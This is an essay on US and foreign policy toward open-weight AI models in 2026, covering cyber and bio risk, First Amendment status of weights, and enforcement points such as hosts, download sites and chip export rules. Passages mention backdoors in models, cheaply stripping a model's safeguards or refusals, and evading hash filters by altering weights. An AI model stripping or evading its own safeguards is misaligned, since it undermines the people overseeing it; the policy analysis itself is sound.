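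Hugging Face needed an open-weight model in July because Claude's guardrails blocked much of its investigation. The July signatories argue from cases like this that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models that are just as good. Stout adds that billions of devices need protection and their owners won't all pay $200 a month for a frontier subscription, while a small open model could check for phishing or review logs on the spot. According to Stout, this is partly why the American defence research agency DARPA released the systems from its AI Cyber Challenge as open source.

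Amodei thinks wide access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. He gives the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials. Developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well, and giving defenders the same model doesn't remove that delay.

Attackers and defenders are more evenly matched in computer security. Defenders can test their own systems before anyone attacks and can fix a flaw for every user at once. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre noted in March 2026 that attacks by current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. But the Firefox experiment with GLM-5.3 worked because users install fixes late.

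The signatories also say that open models are safer because outsiders can examine them, as they can open-source software. The comparison is limited, because a programmer can read source code line by line, but nobody can read 2.8 trillion weights that way. Senator Cotton's office warns that Chinese open-weight models might contain backdoors (hidden behaviour triggered by a secret signal) and that audits offer limited assurance. The warning is fair, but it doesn't favour closed models, since outsiders can examine those even less.

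Closed developers could instead give vetted defenders a version with fewer guardrails. This would probably have solved Hugging Face's problem, but it would do little for a small hospital that no company has vetted, or for foreign customers who lose access overnight, as Anthropic's did in June.

The argument that open models help defenders is therefore decent for hacking and poor for biology. It isn't a reason to skip testing before release in either field, and a regulator could set a stricter limit for biology than for hacking. Better evidence on hacking wouldn't be very hard to collect. Researchers could give the same open model to attackers and defenders of a realistic network and see who gained more. They could also track whether criminals begin exploiting newly repaired flaws more quickly after each major open release.

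### Does restriction at home help foreign models?

Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that if Washington stopped American companies from publishing models, governments and start-ups elsewhere would build on Chinese ones, and China would gain lasting influence over technical standards. It reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, and that developers have made more than 200,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen. The Little Tech Association warned that barring American companies from downloading Chinese models wouldn't stop those models from spreading in other markets, according to The Standard's *Nearly 200 US startups urge Trump administration not to ban Chinese open*.

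Sudden restrictions on closed models may have a similar effect. In August, a group of senators including Kirsten Gillibrand warned that foreign customers would hedge by adopting Chinese systems if Washington could withdraw American ones without notice (Fortune, 2026). The delivery company DoorDash, which signed the July letter, plans to keep its most sensitive tasks with an American provider and give routine analysis to Chinese open models because they cost much less (Fortune, 2026).

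The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) asked the administration to explain the public process and standards by which it decides that a model is too risky. The senators did not ask it to give up on rules, and a published threshold would be one way to meet their request.

The fear of foreign models has several weaknesses as an argument against thresholds in general. The EU applies its thresholds to anyone who puts a model on the European market, so Moonshot gets no advantage there over Mistral. A few weeks of testing is also a much smaller handicap than a ban. American developers of open models lost their lead while no federal rule stopped them from publishing, and money, talent and business strategy probably explain more of that loss than regulation does.

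Amodei would rather slow Chinese developers by restricting chips and distillation. He accepts that safety testing would be effective only if it were global and Beijing took part. Stout thinks chip controls mostly push China to replace American suppliers. If Stout is right, the United States can't count on keeping foreign models behind, which strengthens the case against restricting only its own developers.

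That case is very strong while an equally capable foreign model is already available. It doesn't apply to an American model that is well ahead of every open one, because publishing that model would give Chinese developers, and everyone else, capabilities they didn't have.

The download figures can't show how much business American companies would lose, since many people download models they never use. Records of what customers did after Anthropic's models went offline on 12 June would be more informative. But simply comparing use before and after that date could mislead, because Chinese models had already led weekly use on OpenRouter since about the end of April.

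## Are published weights protected as speech?

The Constitution might prevent American officials from blocking an open release, even if they decided it was too dangerous. The First Amendment bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which ban expression before it occurs. A rule that requires an official's permission to publish something is a prior restraint.

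No American court seems to have decided whether model weights are speech. Requiring Amazon to get a licence from the Commerce Department before posting Ergo's weights would have been a prior restraint on speech only if weights are speech. The nearest precedents concern encryption programs and files for 3D-printed guns.

### Encryption as a munition

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in a mathematical paper, two computer programs and English instructions. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a licence to export any of the three. President Clinton moved these controls to the Commerce Department in 1996. Commerce's rules treated posting encryption software online where foreigners could reach it as an export. They exempted printed code but not the same code on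 a floppy disk.

Bernstein sued, and a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him two to one in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). The majority held that cryptographers use source code, which people can read, to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that it was regulating only what the code did. The judges in the majority replied that a little "direct functionality" did not remove the code's protection as speech. Otherwise, they reasoned, officials could censor speech once computers could follow spoken commands.

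This was a narrow victory. The judges did not rule on object code, the form of a program that computers run. One of the two judges in the majority, Judge Bright, saw merit in the dissent, according to the legal digest Internet Library. Four months later the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. That panel never ruled, and the government let Bernstein post his code. Other courts have often cited the opinion, but it has no legal force.

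Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook freely but might need a licence for the electronic version. The trial judge ruled against him, finding source code too functional to count as protected speech. The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). It held that the First Amendment protects source code, and that courts should consider the code's function when deciding how far the government may regulate it. The court also said that national security can outweigh the interest in speech. It didn't decide whether it did in this case, but sent the case back to the trial judge because Commerce had just changed its rules.

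New rules issued in January 2000 let people post publicly available encryption source code without waiting for a licence, as long as they notified the government. China's proposed automatic licence for open releases would work similarly.

*The Open Weight Paradox* overstates these precedents when it says courts have "consistently held" that code is protected speech and that restraints on publishing it face the strictest review. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeal court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it.

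### Files for making guns

In 2013 the Texas group Defense Distributed posted files for 3D-printing a plastic pistol. The State Department, citing arms-export rules, told the group to take them down. The group sued, arguing that the files were speech and the order a prior restraint.

In 2016 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend the restriction while the case continued. Two of the three judges reasoned that the group would lose its rights only temporarily if it later won, whereas files posted in the meantime would stay available forever. They did not decide whether the files were speech. The dissenting judge would have protected them, citing *Corley*. The government settled in 2018, so this case did not resolve the question either.

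The reasoning about irreversible harm applies well to model weights. A judge who is unsure about the law could keep a model unpublished until the case ends, especially if the developer can sell hosted access in the meantime.

The gun files also led Commerce to narrow the exclusion for published material, which otherwise takes public material outside export control. Since 2020, its regulations have controlled firearm files even after someone posts them online, if the files are ready for a machine to use. Commerce could write a similar rule for model weights, though the existence of the gun-file rule doesn't prove that either rule is constitutional.

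### Do weights express anything?

The digital-rights group EFF, which represented Bernstein, argues that restrictions on AI models raise the same speech concerns as the old encryption controls. Michel Paradis went further in Lawfare in 2024, arguing that laws aimed at large language models regulate "pure speech" and should face the strictest review. Researchers exchange weights, examine them and publish what they find, and some interpretability research requires the weights themselves because a written description of the model is not enough.

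Rozenshtein (2024) disagrees in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. A programmer can read source code and follow the idea behind it, but even an expert learns almost nothing from reading a model's billions of weights. People mainly use weights to run the model. In this respect, weights resemble object code much more than source code.

Rozenshtein also borrows a padlock example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make padlocks speech. If an object counted as speech whenever people could learn about it by examining it, the First Amendment would cover every object.

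One reply is that weights are scientific data, like the raw output of a DNA sequencer, which people don't normally read either. Rozenshtein accepts that the First Amendment may protect scientific data but argues that people mostly use weights to run a model, not to describe the world. This seems right for most people who download Kimi. It's less convincing for a university group that publishes a small altered model so that others can check its findings. A court could protect the university's release and still allow controls on Kimi.

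Weights have a weaker claim to protection than gun files in one respect, because an engineer can open a gun file and see the parts of the gun, while nobody can read weights that way. Their claim is stronger in another respect, because a language model produces text. Rozenshtein compares models to video games. The government can't ban the sale of a game merely because its object code is unreadable, since players have a right to the game itself. People may likewise have a right to use a model, though Rozenshtein notes that most of them use hosted services and don't need the weights.

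*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) also concludes that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms but not the weights. It nevertheless classifies limits on open release as an administrative prior restraint.

The argument against treating weights in general as speech looks stronger, mainly because so few people use them to communicate ideas. But the judges in *Bernstein* relied on evidence of how cryptographers used code, and a developer could bring similar evidence from researchers who work with weights.

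### How strictly would a court review the licence?

Judges apply different tests depending on what a law restricts. Suppose the Commerce Department refuses to let an American company publish a model that is very good at hacking.

| Level of review | When it would apply | What the government must show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | Weights aren't speech | A legitimate aim and a reasonable way of pursuing it | The government wins |
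| Intermediate scrutiny | Weights are speech, but the rule targets their function | An important aim unrelated to suppressing speech, and no more restriction than necessary | Depends on the evidence |
| Strict scrutiny | The rule targets what the weights express | A compelling aim and a narrowly tailored rule | The government usually loses |

The research institute LawAI notes that laws rarely survive strict scrutiny. The choice of test can therefore decide the case. According to Internet Library, the trial judge in Junger applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the encryption controls. The Ninth Circuit treated similar controls as a prior restraint and struck them down.

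The Sixth Circuit has said that, under intermediate scrutiny, the government must prove that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule will actually reduce them. Tests like those on Kimi K3 would help show that the harms are real, but it would be hard to show that a rule reduces them if an equally capable Chinese model were already online. Marginal risk could therefore become a legal question as well as a policy one. The government would have a much stronger case for restricting a model well ahead of every published one.

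The reason for refusing a licence could matter too. Officials who fear that a model will break into networks by itself are objecting to what it does. But if they fear that it will explain how to grow a virus, they are objecting to information, and a judge might be more inclined to apply strict scrutiny. A ban based on biology could therefore be harder to defend than one based on hacking, even though a biological attack might kill far more people.

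In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The justices assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and found that the law passed intermediate scrutiny. The Nation (2025) welcomed the ruling for AI regulation because the Court hadn't accepted that all regulation of social media needs heightened review. But the Court based its decision on a foreign adversary's access to Americans' data, so the ruling gives limited support for stopping an American company from publishing its own model. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that the Court's rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

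### What safeguards would a licence need?

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections anyway. This is sensible because, if Congress left the protections out and a court later held that weights are speech, the court could strike down the whole system, and developers could publish dangerous models before Congress replaced it. The protections would be useful even if weights are not speech, since developers need some defence against an official who never decides on their application or who favours a competitor.

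The standard safeguards come from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. As the Ninth Circuit summarised them in *Bernstein*:

- The restraint may last only for a brief, specified period.
- A court must be able to review it quickly.
- The government must go to court to keep the ban in place, and it must prove its case there.

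The encryption rules failed this test. Commerce had to decide on an application within 90 days or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. An applicant who lost could appeal within the department, without a firm deadline, but couldn't take the final decision to court. The judges didn't say whether 90 days would have been short enough by itself.

A licence for weights might not need all of these safeguards. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a permit system for large events in Chicago's parks did not need the *Freedman* procedures because permits did not depend on what people would say at the events. Officials still had to follow clear standards that a court could enforce. Commerce could argue that its licensing decisions also ignore content and depend only on a model's abilities. That argument would be more believable for hacking than for biology.

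### Could the safeguards work for a frontier model?

Testing a frontier model takes much longer than the afternoon a film board needs to watch a film. One possible timetable would give the agency 30 days, the maximum in the White House's voluntary review, to approve the release or ask a court to block it. The 30 days would start when the developer handed over the weights and everything needed to run and fine-tune them. If the agency went to court, the court would have another 30 days to decide. The developer could publish if either deadline passed without action.

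Thirty days seems workable for testing a model's hacking ability. British and American testers published preliminary results on Kimi K3 seven days after its launch, as Woodward and Rogoyski record, though they could run only some of their tests on Moonshot's hosted service. With the weights, they could have tested more and tried fine-tuning the model. In biology, the agency would have to rely on exams and partial tasks, because a trial with novices in a real laboratory would take too long.

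Sixty days is a long wait for an open developer when the best open model trails the closed frontier by only about three months. The developer could reduce its losses by selling hosted access in the meantime, but that would not help users who need to run the model themselves.

A deadline is riskier for the public with models than with films. If the film board missed its deadline, the state could still prosecute the cinema and stop further showings, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. Congress could allow one short extension, approved by a judge, when early tests give a specific reason for concern. An unlimited extension would bring back the flaw in the encryption rules.

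Placing the burden of proof on the government also favours publication when there is doubt. This conflicts with the practical case for starting with hosted access when tests are inconclusive. Congress could reduce the conflict by, for example, requiring the agency to show that the model completed a defined set of attacks after fine-tuning and that no published model could do the same. This would be much easier than proving that a particular criminal will use the model. A judge could examine any classified evidence in private, but the developer would need to learn enough about it to respond.

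The White House's review framework was still secret in October, so it was unclear even which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*). If Commerce used an is-informed letter to stop an upload, the developer would have to sue to get it lifted, whereas *Freedman* puts the burden of going to court on the government.

### Why hosted access is a different question

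Customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a court would have to consider the text the model writes and the people who want to read it, without having to decide whether the weights are speech. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues for protecting this text and criticises one of the first judges to consider the matter, who doubted that "words strung together by an LLM are speech". Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the text as the product of a tool people use, though not necessarily as the model's own speech.

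Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, argues that chatbots get much weaker protection than social media because they respond to individual users rather than serving as a public square. He mainly defends rules such as age checks and parental oversight. A government could accept that argument and still struggle to justify cutting off access for every adult who uses Claude to draft contracts.

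Restrictions on hosted access may therefore raise a stronger speech claim than restrictions on weights, because people can read a model's answers. But a host can block particular uses and allow the rest, and a judge might expect the government to try that narrower measure first. The June 2026 lawsuit over Anthropic's models raised a related claim under the ban on controlling "informational materials", and according to the Harvard Law Review, Fable and its answers arguably qualify. A ruling on that point could help users of hosted models without settling whether a developer may publish weights.

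A ban on downloading Chinese models might violate Americans' First Amendment rights. Moonshot probably can't claim those rights for what it does in China, but Americans have some right to receive information from abroad. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from other countries. That precedent may cover downloads of Moonshot's Kimi models, depending on whether weights count as information under the First Amendment.

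These are American rules, and other legal systems work differently. The European Convention on Human Rights also protects expression, but it expressly allows restrictions that are set out in law and necessary in a democratic society, for example to protect national security. A European court would probably focus less on whether weights are speech and more on whether the restriction was proportionate. China's constitution mentions freedom of speech too, but Chinese courts don't strike down laws for violating it, so Moonshot couldn't realistically use it to challenge a refused export licence.

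## Where can rules still reach once weights are public?

Even if American courts allowed the government to ban an open-weight model, officials couldn't delete copies people had already saved. Open Source For You reports that U.S. officials acknowledge this for models that companies have downloaded and run on their own servers. The AI reporter Tony Peng concludes that a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans, while "bad actors abroad would simply download them".

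MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, quotes Peng and disagrees. People need somewhere to download a model and hardware to run it on, and American companies own many of the sites and data centres they use. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also thinks export controls can still work after publication, "but only at the right chokepoints". Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it. That depends mostly on whom the ban binds, which could be download sites, cloud hosts, companies that build products on the model, government suppliers or the chip trade.

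### Download sites

A rule could require Hugging Face and similar sites to take down a named model and refuse new uploads of it. A site can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short string computed from the file. But changing even one weight changes the hash, so a fine-tuned or compressed version would not match. The site could also run statistical tests of whether an upload was derived from the banned model, but these take computing power and would sometimes flag the wrong model.

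People could also get the file from a site in another country, or from a file-sharing network in which users send each other pieces of it. The file's size is only a minor obstacle, since at one byte per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro would take about two and a half days to download over a 100-megabit home connection.

How much a ban on an open-weight model would harm lawful users depends on whether it covers the model's variants. If a ban on Alibaba's Qwen covered its more than 200,000 variants, Hugging Face would have to delete many harmless translation and medical models. If it covered only the original, anyone could get around it by uploading a slightly altered copy.

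A milder rule could let sites keep hosting the model but require them to check who downloads it. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would require such checks, and that the checks would destroy open access and do little to prevent domestic misuse. The checks would also fail as soon as one approved person passed on a copy.

### Why large models need hosts

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that open weights are usable by anyone "with access to the needed computing power". For the largest models, few people have that much. The memory needed for the weights alone, in bytes, is

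$$M = \frac{N b}{8},$$

where $N$ is the total number of weights and $b$ is the number of bits used to store each one. At 8 bits, this gives 2.8 terabytes for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of Kimi fills at least 35 of them.

A user could keep the weights on a disk and read only those the model needs for each token. Kimi uses about 104 billion weights per token. A fast home drive reads roughly 7 gigabytes a second, so each token would take about 15 seconds. An attack that required a million tokens of output would take nearly six months.

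Most people who want to use Kimi for serious work will rent chips, so a rule could apply to the companies that rent them out. The simplest rule would forbid American cloud companies from offering a named model as a ready-made service. Officials could check compliance by looking at each company's catalogue.

It's harder to stop a customer who rents bare servers and installs the model on them. The host knows who is paying and how many chips they use, but it doesn't normally look at their files. To enforce a ban, it would have to inspect what its customers run, and some of those customers are hospitals and law firms with confidential data. A more moderate rule would make hosts verify the identity of anyone who rents a few dozen advanced chips, keep basic records and act on reports of abuse. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* similarly emphasises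 cloud services, APIs, identity systems and monitoring over restrictions on hardware.

Customers could still go to foreign hosts. MacCarthy overstates his case when he writes that bad actors would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on servers from companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Huawei supports Kimi on its own chips, and an intelligence service can buy 35 chips itself.

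Banning American hosts from serving models such as Qwen could also weaken oversight of lawful users. Airbnb says it runs its Chinese models only through approved American providers, which keep its data separate. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) notes that such providers may offer contractual protections, support and established security controls. If these providers had to drop Qwen, some customers would move it to their own servers, where no outside company could notice misuse. This is a good reason to give hosts duties and let them keep serving the model.

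The bank breaches in South Korea in September and October 2026 show why these duties might matter. According to public reports cited by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), the attacker used a Chinese AI hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If the tool used a hosted model, the host might have noticed the attack and closed the account, but if the attacker ran a private copy, nobody else could have seen its requests.

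### Smaller versions weaken the hosts' position

Distillation and compression are two common ways to get a large model's abilities onto a smaller machine. Compression stores each weight in fewer bits, with some loss of accuracy. The table gives the memory needed for the weights alone. Its two smaller models are illustrations.

| Model | Weights | Bits per weight | Memory | Smallest practical hardware |
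|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 8 | 2.8 TB | 35 H100 chips |
| The same, compressed | 2.8 trillion | 4 | 1.4 TB | 18 H100 chips |
| Distilled student | 30 billion | 4 | 15 GB | A good home graphics card |
| Very small student | 3 billion | 4 | 1.5 GB | A recent phone |

Compression alone therefore doesn't let most people do without a host, but distillation can. Hedlin (2026) observes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models already run on a personal device, and links to Meta's Muse Glimmer as an example. Rules on hosts wouldn't affect someone who runs a model on their own device.

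The student will usually be worse than its teacher, especially at long tasks such as breaking into a whole network. A rule on hosts could therefore restrict access to the strongest open models for a while, even if weaker ones are widely available. But small models keep improving. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) notes that more efficient algorithms and better ways of running models let AI run on more kinds of device without much extra computing power. Nobody can predict with much confidence when a home computer will be able to run something as good at hacking as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Researchers could track progress by running the hacking tests every few months on the best model that fits on a single graphics card.

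### Does a leaky ban still help?

MacCarthy compares a ban on dangerous open models to laws against guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse images. People break all of these laws, but governments still think they're worth having. He expects a ban to drive a model underground and make it unattractive to ordinary companies and users.

The comparison with guns makes a ban look easier to enforce than it would be, because each gun has to be manufactured and carried across a border, while copying a file costs almost nothing. Pirated films are a closer match. Copyright law hasn't removed them from the internet, though it keeps them out of cinemas and off the big streaming services. A ban on Kimi would probably work the same way. Large American companies would stop using it within weeks, while people who were already breaking the law could keep their copies. Peng is right that the burden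 would fall mainly on lawful users.

But some criminals would give up too. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting access to a provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily. For common crimes, making a model harder to use can help a lot. If a ban deterred half the gangs that would have used Kimi to attack companies, many companies would escape an attack. For a biological weapon, however, one capable group with one copy may be enough. A ban that some groups can evade is therefore least effective against rare catastrophes, even though preventing them would be the best reason to have one.

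A ban's harm to lawful users also matters. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, it used GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. It could also run the model on its own hardware without sending sensitive records to anyone. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, cites this case in arguing against an outright ban on foreign open models. Under such a ban, Hugging Face would have had to do without the model or break the law during an emergency.

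MacCarthy accepts that American law can't easily reach data centres and companies abroad. He proposes cooperating with China on narrow technical risks, which he thinks is feasible because the two countries' police already work together against online scam centres and child abuse networks. Chinese cooperation could stop Moonshot from uploading its next model, but it couldn't retrieve copies of models already released.

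### Companies that build on open models

A rule could also apply to companies that build models into their products. It might ban them from using certain models, or only require them to disclose which ones they use. These companies are easy to find and have a lot to lose, so most would comply.

The rule would be harder to follow for a company that doesn't know what is in the software it buys. The House Committee on Homeland Security describes how a model can pass from one product to another under a new name, without disclosure of its origin. Cursor, a popular coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, so a bank that bans Kimi might still have programmers who use it through Cursor. Replacing a model can also take months of work.

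The committee and the House Select Committee on China began investigating American companies' use of Chinese models in April 2026. They sent letters to Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. The chairmen still recognised in the DoorDash letter that companies may choose these models because they perform competitively, cost less and are easier to customise (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

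The committees published their findings on 20 November. They compared the spread of Chinese models to that of telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the 12 recommendations include an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The committees also want to bar Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and to build an American open-weight alternative. None of these recommendations is binding.

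*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story from the same day carried by AsiaOne, reports that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed a milder measure, which would make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people described the plan to Reuters, but it was unclear whether it was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

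Disclosure would be a small burden for most companies, and customers and investigators would learn where the models are. It would not stop a criminal with a private copy. Disclosing only a model's country of origin might also mislead people. AsiaOne reports that Thomson Reuters, which owns Reuters, substantially retrained its copy of Qwen and runs it entirely on its own infrastructure. A customer might reasonably consider this less risky than sending data to a service in China, but both would carry the same label.

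### Government purchasing

Governments can refuse to buy products that contain a given model without banning the model for everyone else. The rule applies to suppliers, who have a strong reason to comply because they want the contracts. The main drawbacks are that agencies lose cheap tools and suppliers have to trace every model in their software.

One purchasing measure already in force is the Pentagon's ban on direct contracts with companies that it considers linked to the Chinese military. Its list of these companies grew to 188 in June 2026, including Alibaba and Baidu. Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026) reports that the ban took effect on 30 June. Alibaba denied military ties and threatened to sue.

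This measure fits open weights poorly. An American contractor can download Qwen without signing anything with Alibaba, so a ban on direct contracts doesn't clearly stop the contractor from using the model in a defence product. A purchasing rule would have to name the models, and probably models derived from them, as well as the companies. Even agencies may not know which models they are running. In September, Reuters found that a federal website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, although the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

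### Sanctions and the Entity List

Much of the pressure for harsher measures comes from accusations of distillation. In April 2026, Michael Kratsios accused China of stealing from American AI laboratories on an "industrial scale", and three months later he accused Moonshot. If the second accusation is true, it could justify punishing the company, but distillation may not explain much of Kimi's ability. Uren quotes Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive whose employer would gain from the accusation, as doubting that distillation could explain away Kimi K3's performance.

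Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent mentioned both sanctions and the Entity List, which names foreign companies and organisations that exporters may supply only with a licence. If Commerce listed Moonshot, the company would have more trouble getting American chips and software, but Americans could still download and run Kimi, because the list restricts only exports to the company. Treasury sanctions could go further by forbidding Americans to deal with Moonshot at all, though the emergency-powers law's protection for informational materials might cover a free download.

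Being on the Entity List has not stopped Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, from releasing strong open models. The House Committee on Homeland Security cites an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete attack programs about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. The committee adds that anyone could remove the model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing.

*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list in June, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July, it seemed certain to Uren that some Chinese technology companies would be added over AI models. Four months later, AsiaOne reported that officials had stopped short of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies.

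Commerce added seven companies in Southeast Asia to the Entity List in late November. One was a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba and the other six had ties to the data-centre company Megaspeed, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The department cited a "significant risk" that the companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, according to the rule as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). It did not state in the rule that any diversion had occurred, and the listings had nothing to do with Alibaba's Qwen models.

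| American measure, 2026 | Status at the end of November | Does it restrict use of published weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon ban on direct contracts with Alibaba and Baidu | Adopted | Not clearly |
| State Department warning about Chinese models, 8 July | Issued, not binding | No |
| DeepSeek on the Entity List | Approved by a panel, not adopted | It would not |
| Sanctions or a listing for Moonshot | Threatened, not adopted | A listing would not; sanctions might |
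| Bill of materials and bans in federal contracts and infrastructure | Recommended by House chairmen | The bans would |
| Public disclosure by companies | Under discussion | No |
| Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed on the Entity List | Adopted | No, it concerns chips |
| Licences for remote use of advanced chips | Adopted | No |

### The November rule on remote use of chips

American rules already required a licence to send advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips in other firms' data centres abroad. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted this too. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that will provide a "significant" amount of computing to certain foreign companies. The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, which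 includes China. Officials decide applications case by case.

The rule mainly binds chip sellers and data-centre owners, who must find out who owns their customers. It also applies when a data centre takes on a large Chinese customer after the chips have arrived. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social networks. It now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American parents are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports the sales.

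Commerce attached the licence to the chips, not to the customer's remote access, so it didn't have to rely on the doubtful argument in its June letter to Anthropic that using a hosted service is an export. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's assertions about the legal status of earlier data-centre deals "contestable", and the public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

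The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

$$\text{TPP} \approx 1979 \times 8 \approx 15{,}800$$

The limit therefore equals about 760 H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, a reasonable assumption for a large training run, they would perform about $6 \times 10^{17}$ operations per second.

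| Task | Operations | Time at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model at California's threshold | $10^{26}$ | About 5 years |
| Pre-train a model roughly like Kimi K3.1 Pro | $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ | Nearly 8 months |
| Fine-tune such a model on 300 million tokens | $1.8 \times 10^{20}$ | 5 minutes |

By these rough estimates, the rule may slow the training of future models, because a Chinese developer that relied on rented chips abroad would need a licensed data centre or much more time. It could try to split the work across several sites that each stay below the limit, but the rule adds together data centres that are networked to work as a unit, which would probably include sites training a single model.

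Developers can also use chips inside China, including Huawei's, or act through a customer whose ownership is hard to trace. Chatham House finds evidence that chip controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources, but notes that DeepSeek still developed competitive open-weight models. The new rule closes one route, so its effect will depend on how much Chinese developers relied on renting chips abroad. They could also train more efficiently, which would make their models cheaper for everyone to run.

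The rule can't restrict the use of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Running one copy takes less than 5% of the chips that the limit allows, so even a Chinese company could host it abroad without a licence. A host in Brazil that serves only Brazilian customers isn't subject to the limit, though it may now need a licence to import its chips. Removing Kimi's refusals also takes far less computing than the rule was written to cover.

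### Controls built into chips

Licences for chips depend on what sellers know and on what buyers tell them. Some proposals would therefore build checks into the hardware.

Location checks are the simplest kind of on-chip control. A server in a known place sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip look further away, but can't make it look closer. Senator Tom Cotton proposed location checks for exported AI chips in the Chip Security Act in May 2025.

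Such a check could help Commerce find smuggled chips. It wouldn't show that a Chinese company was renting a chip in Malaysia, because the chip would be where it was supposed to be. It also wouldn't show which model the chip was running.

Under another design, a chip would stop working unless it regularly received a signed permit. This could disable smuggled chips and force a host to obey an order about a particular model. But officials could shut down a lawful data centre just as easily. Foreign buyers have some reason to worry about that after losing access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without warning in June. A criminal or hostile government that stole the signing key could also try to shut down chips used by hospitals and banks.

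Only a chip that checked which model it was running could restrict a published model directly. It might block weights on a list, but a small change to the weights would defeat the list, just as it would defeat a filter on Hugging Face. The chip could instead run only approved weights. This would be harder to evade, but every hospital or university that fine-tuned a model would need approval for the result, and people would lose most of the independence they wanted from open weights.

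These designs differ a lot in their risks to civil liberties. A location check on a data centre reveals roughly where a large building is, while the same check on a laptop could track its owner. Reports on what a chip is running could show that a newspaper was analysing leaked documents, or that a lawyer was working on a case against the government. A government that at first meant only to look for weapons work could later use the same reporting against its critics, and governments with weaker courts would probably ask for it too.

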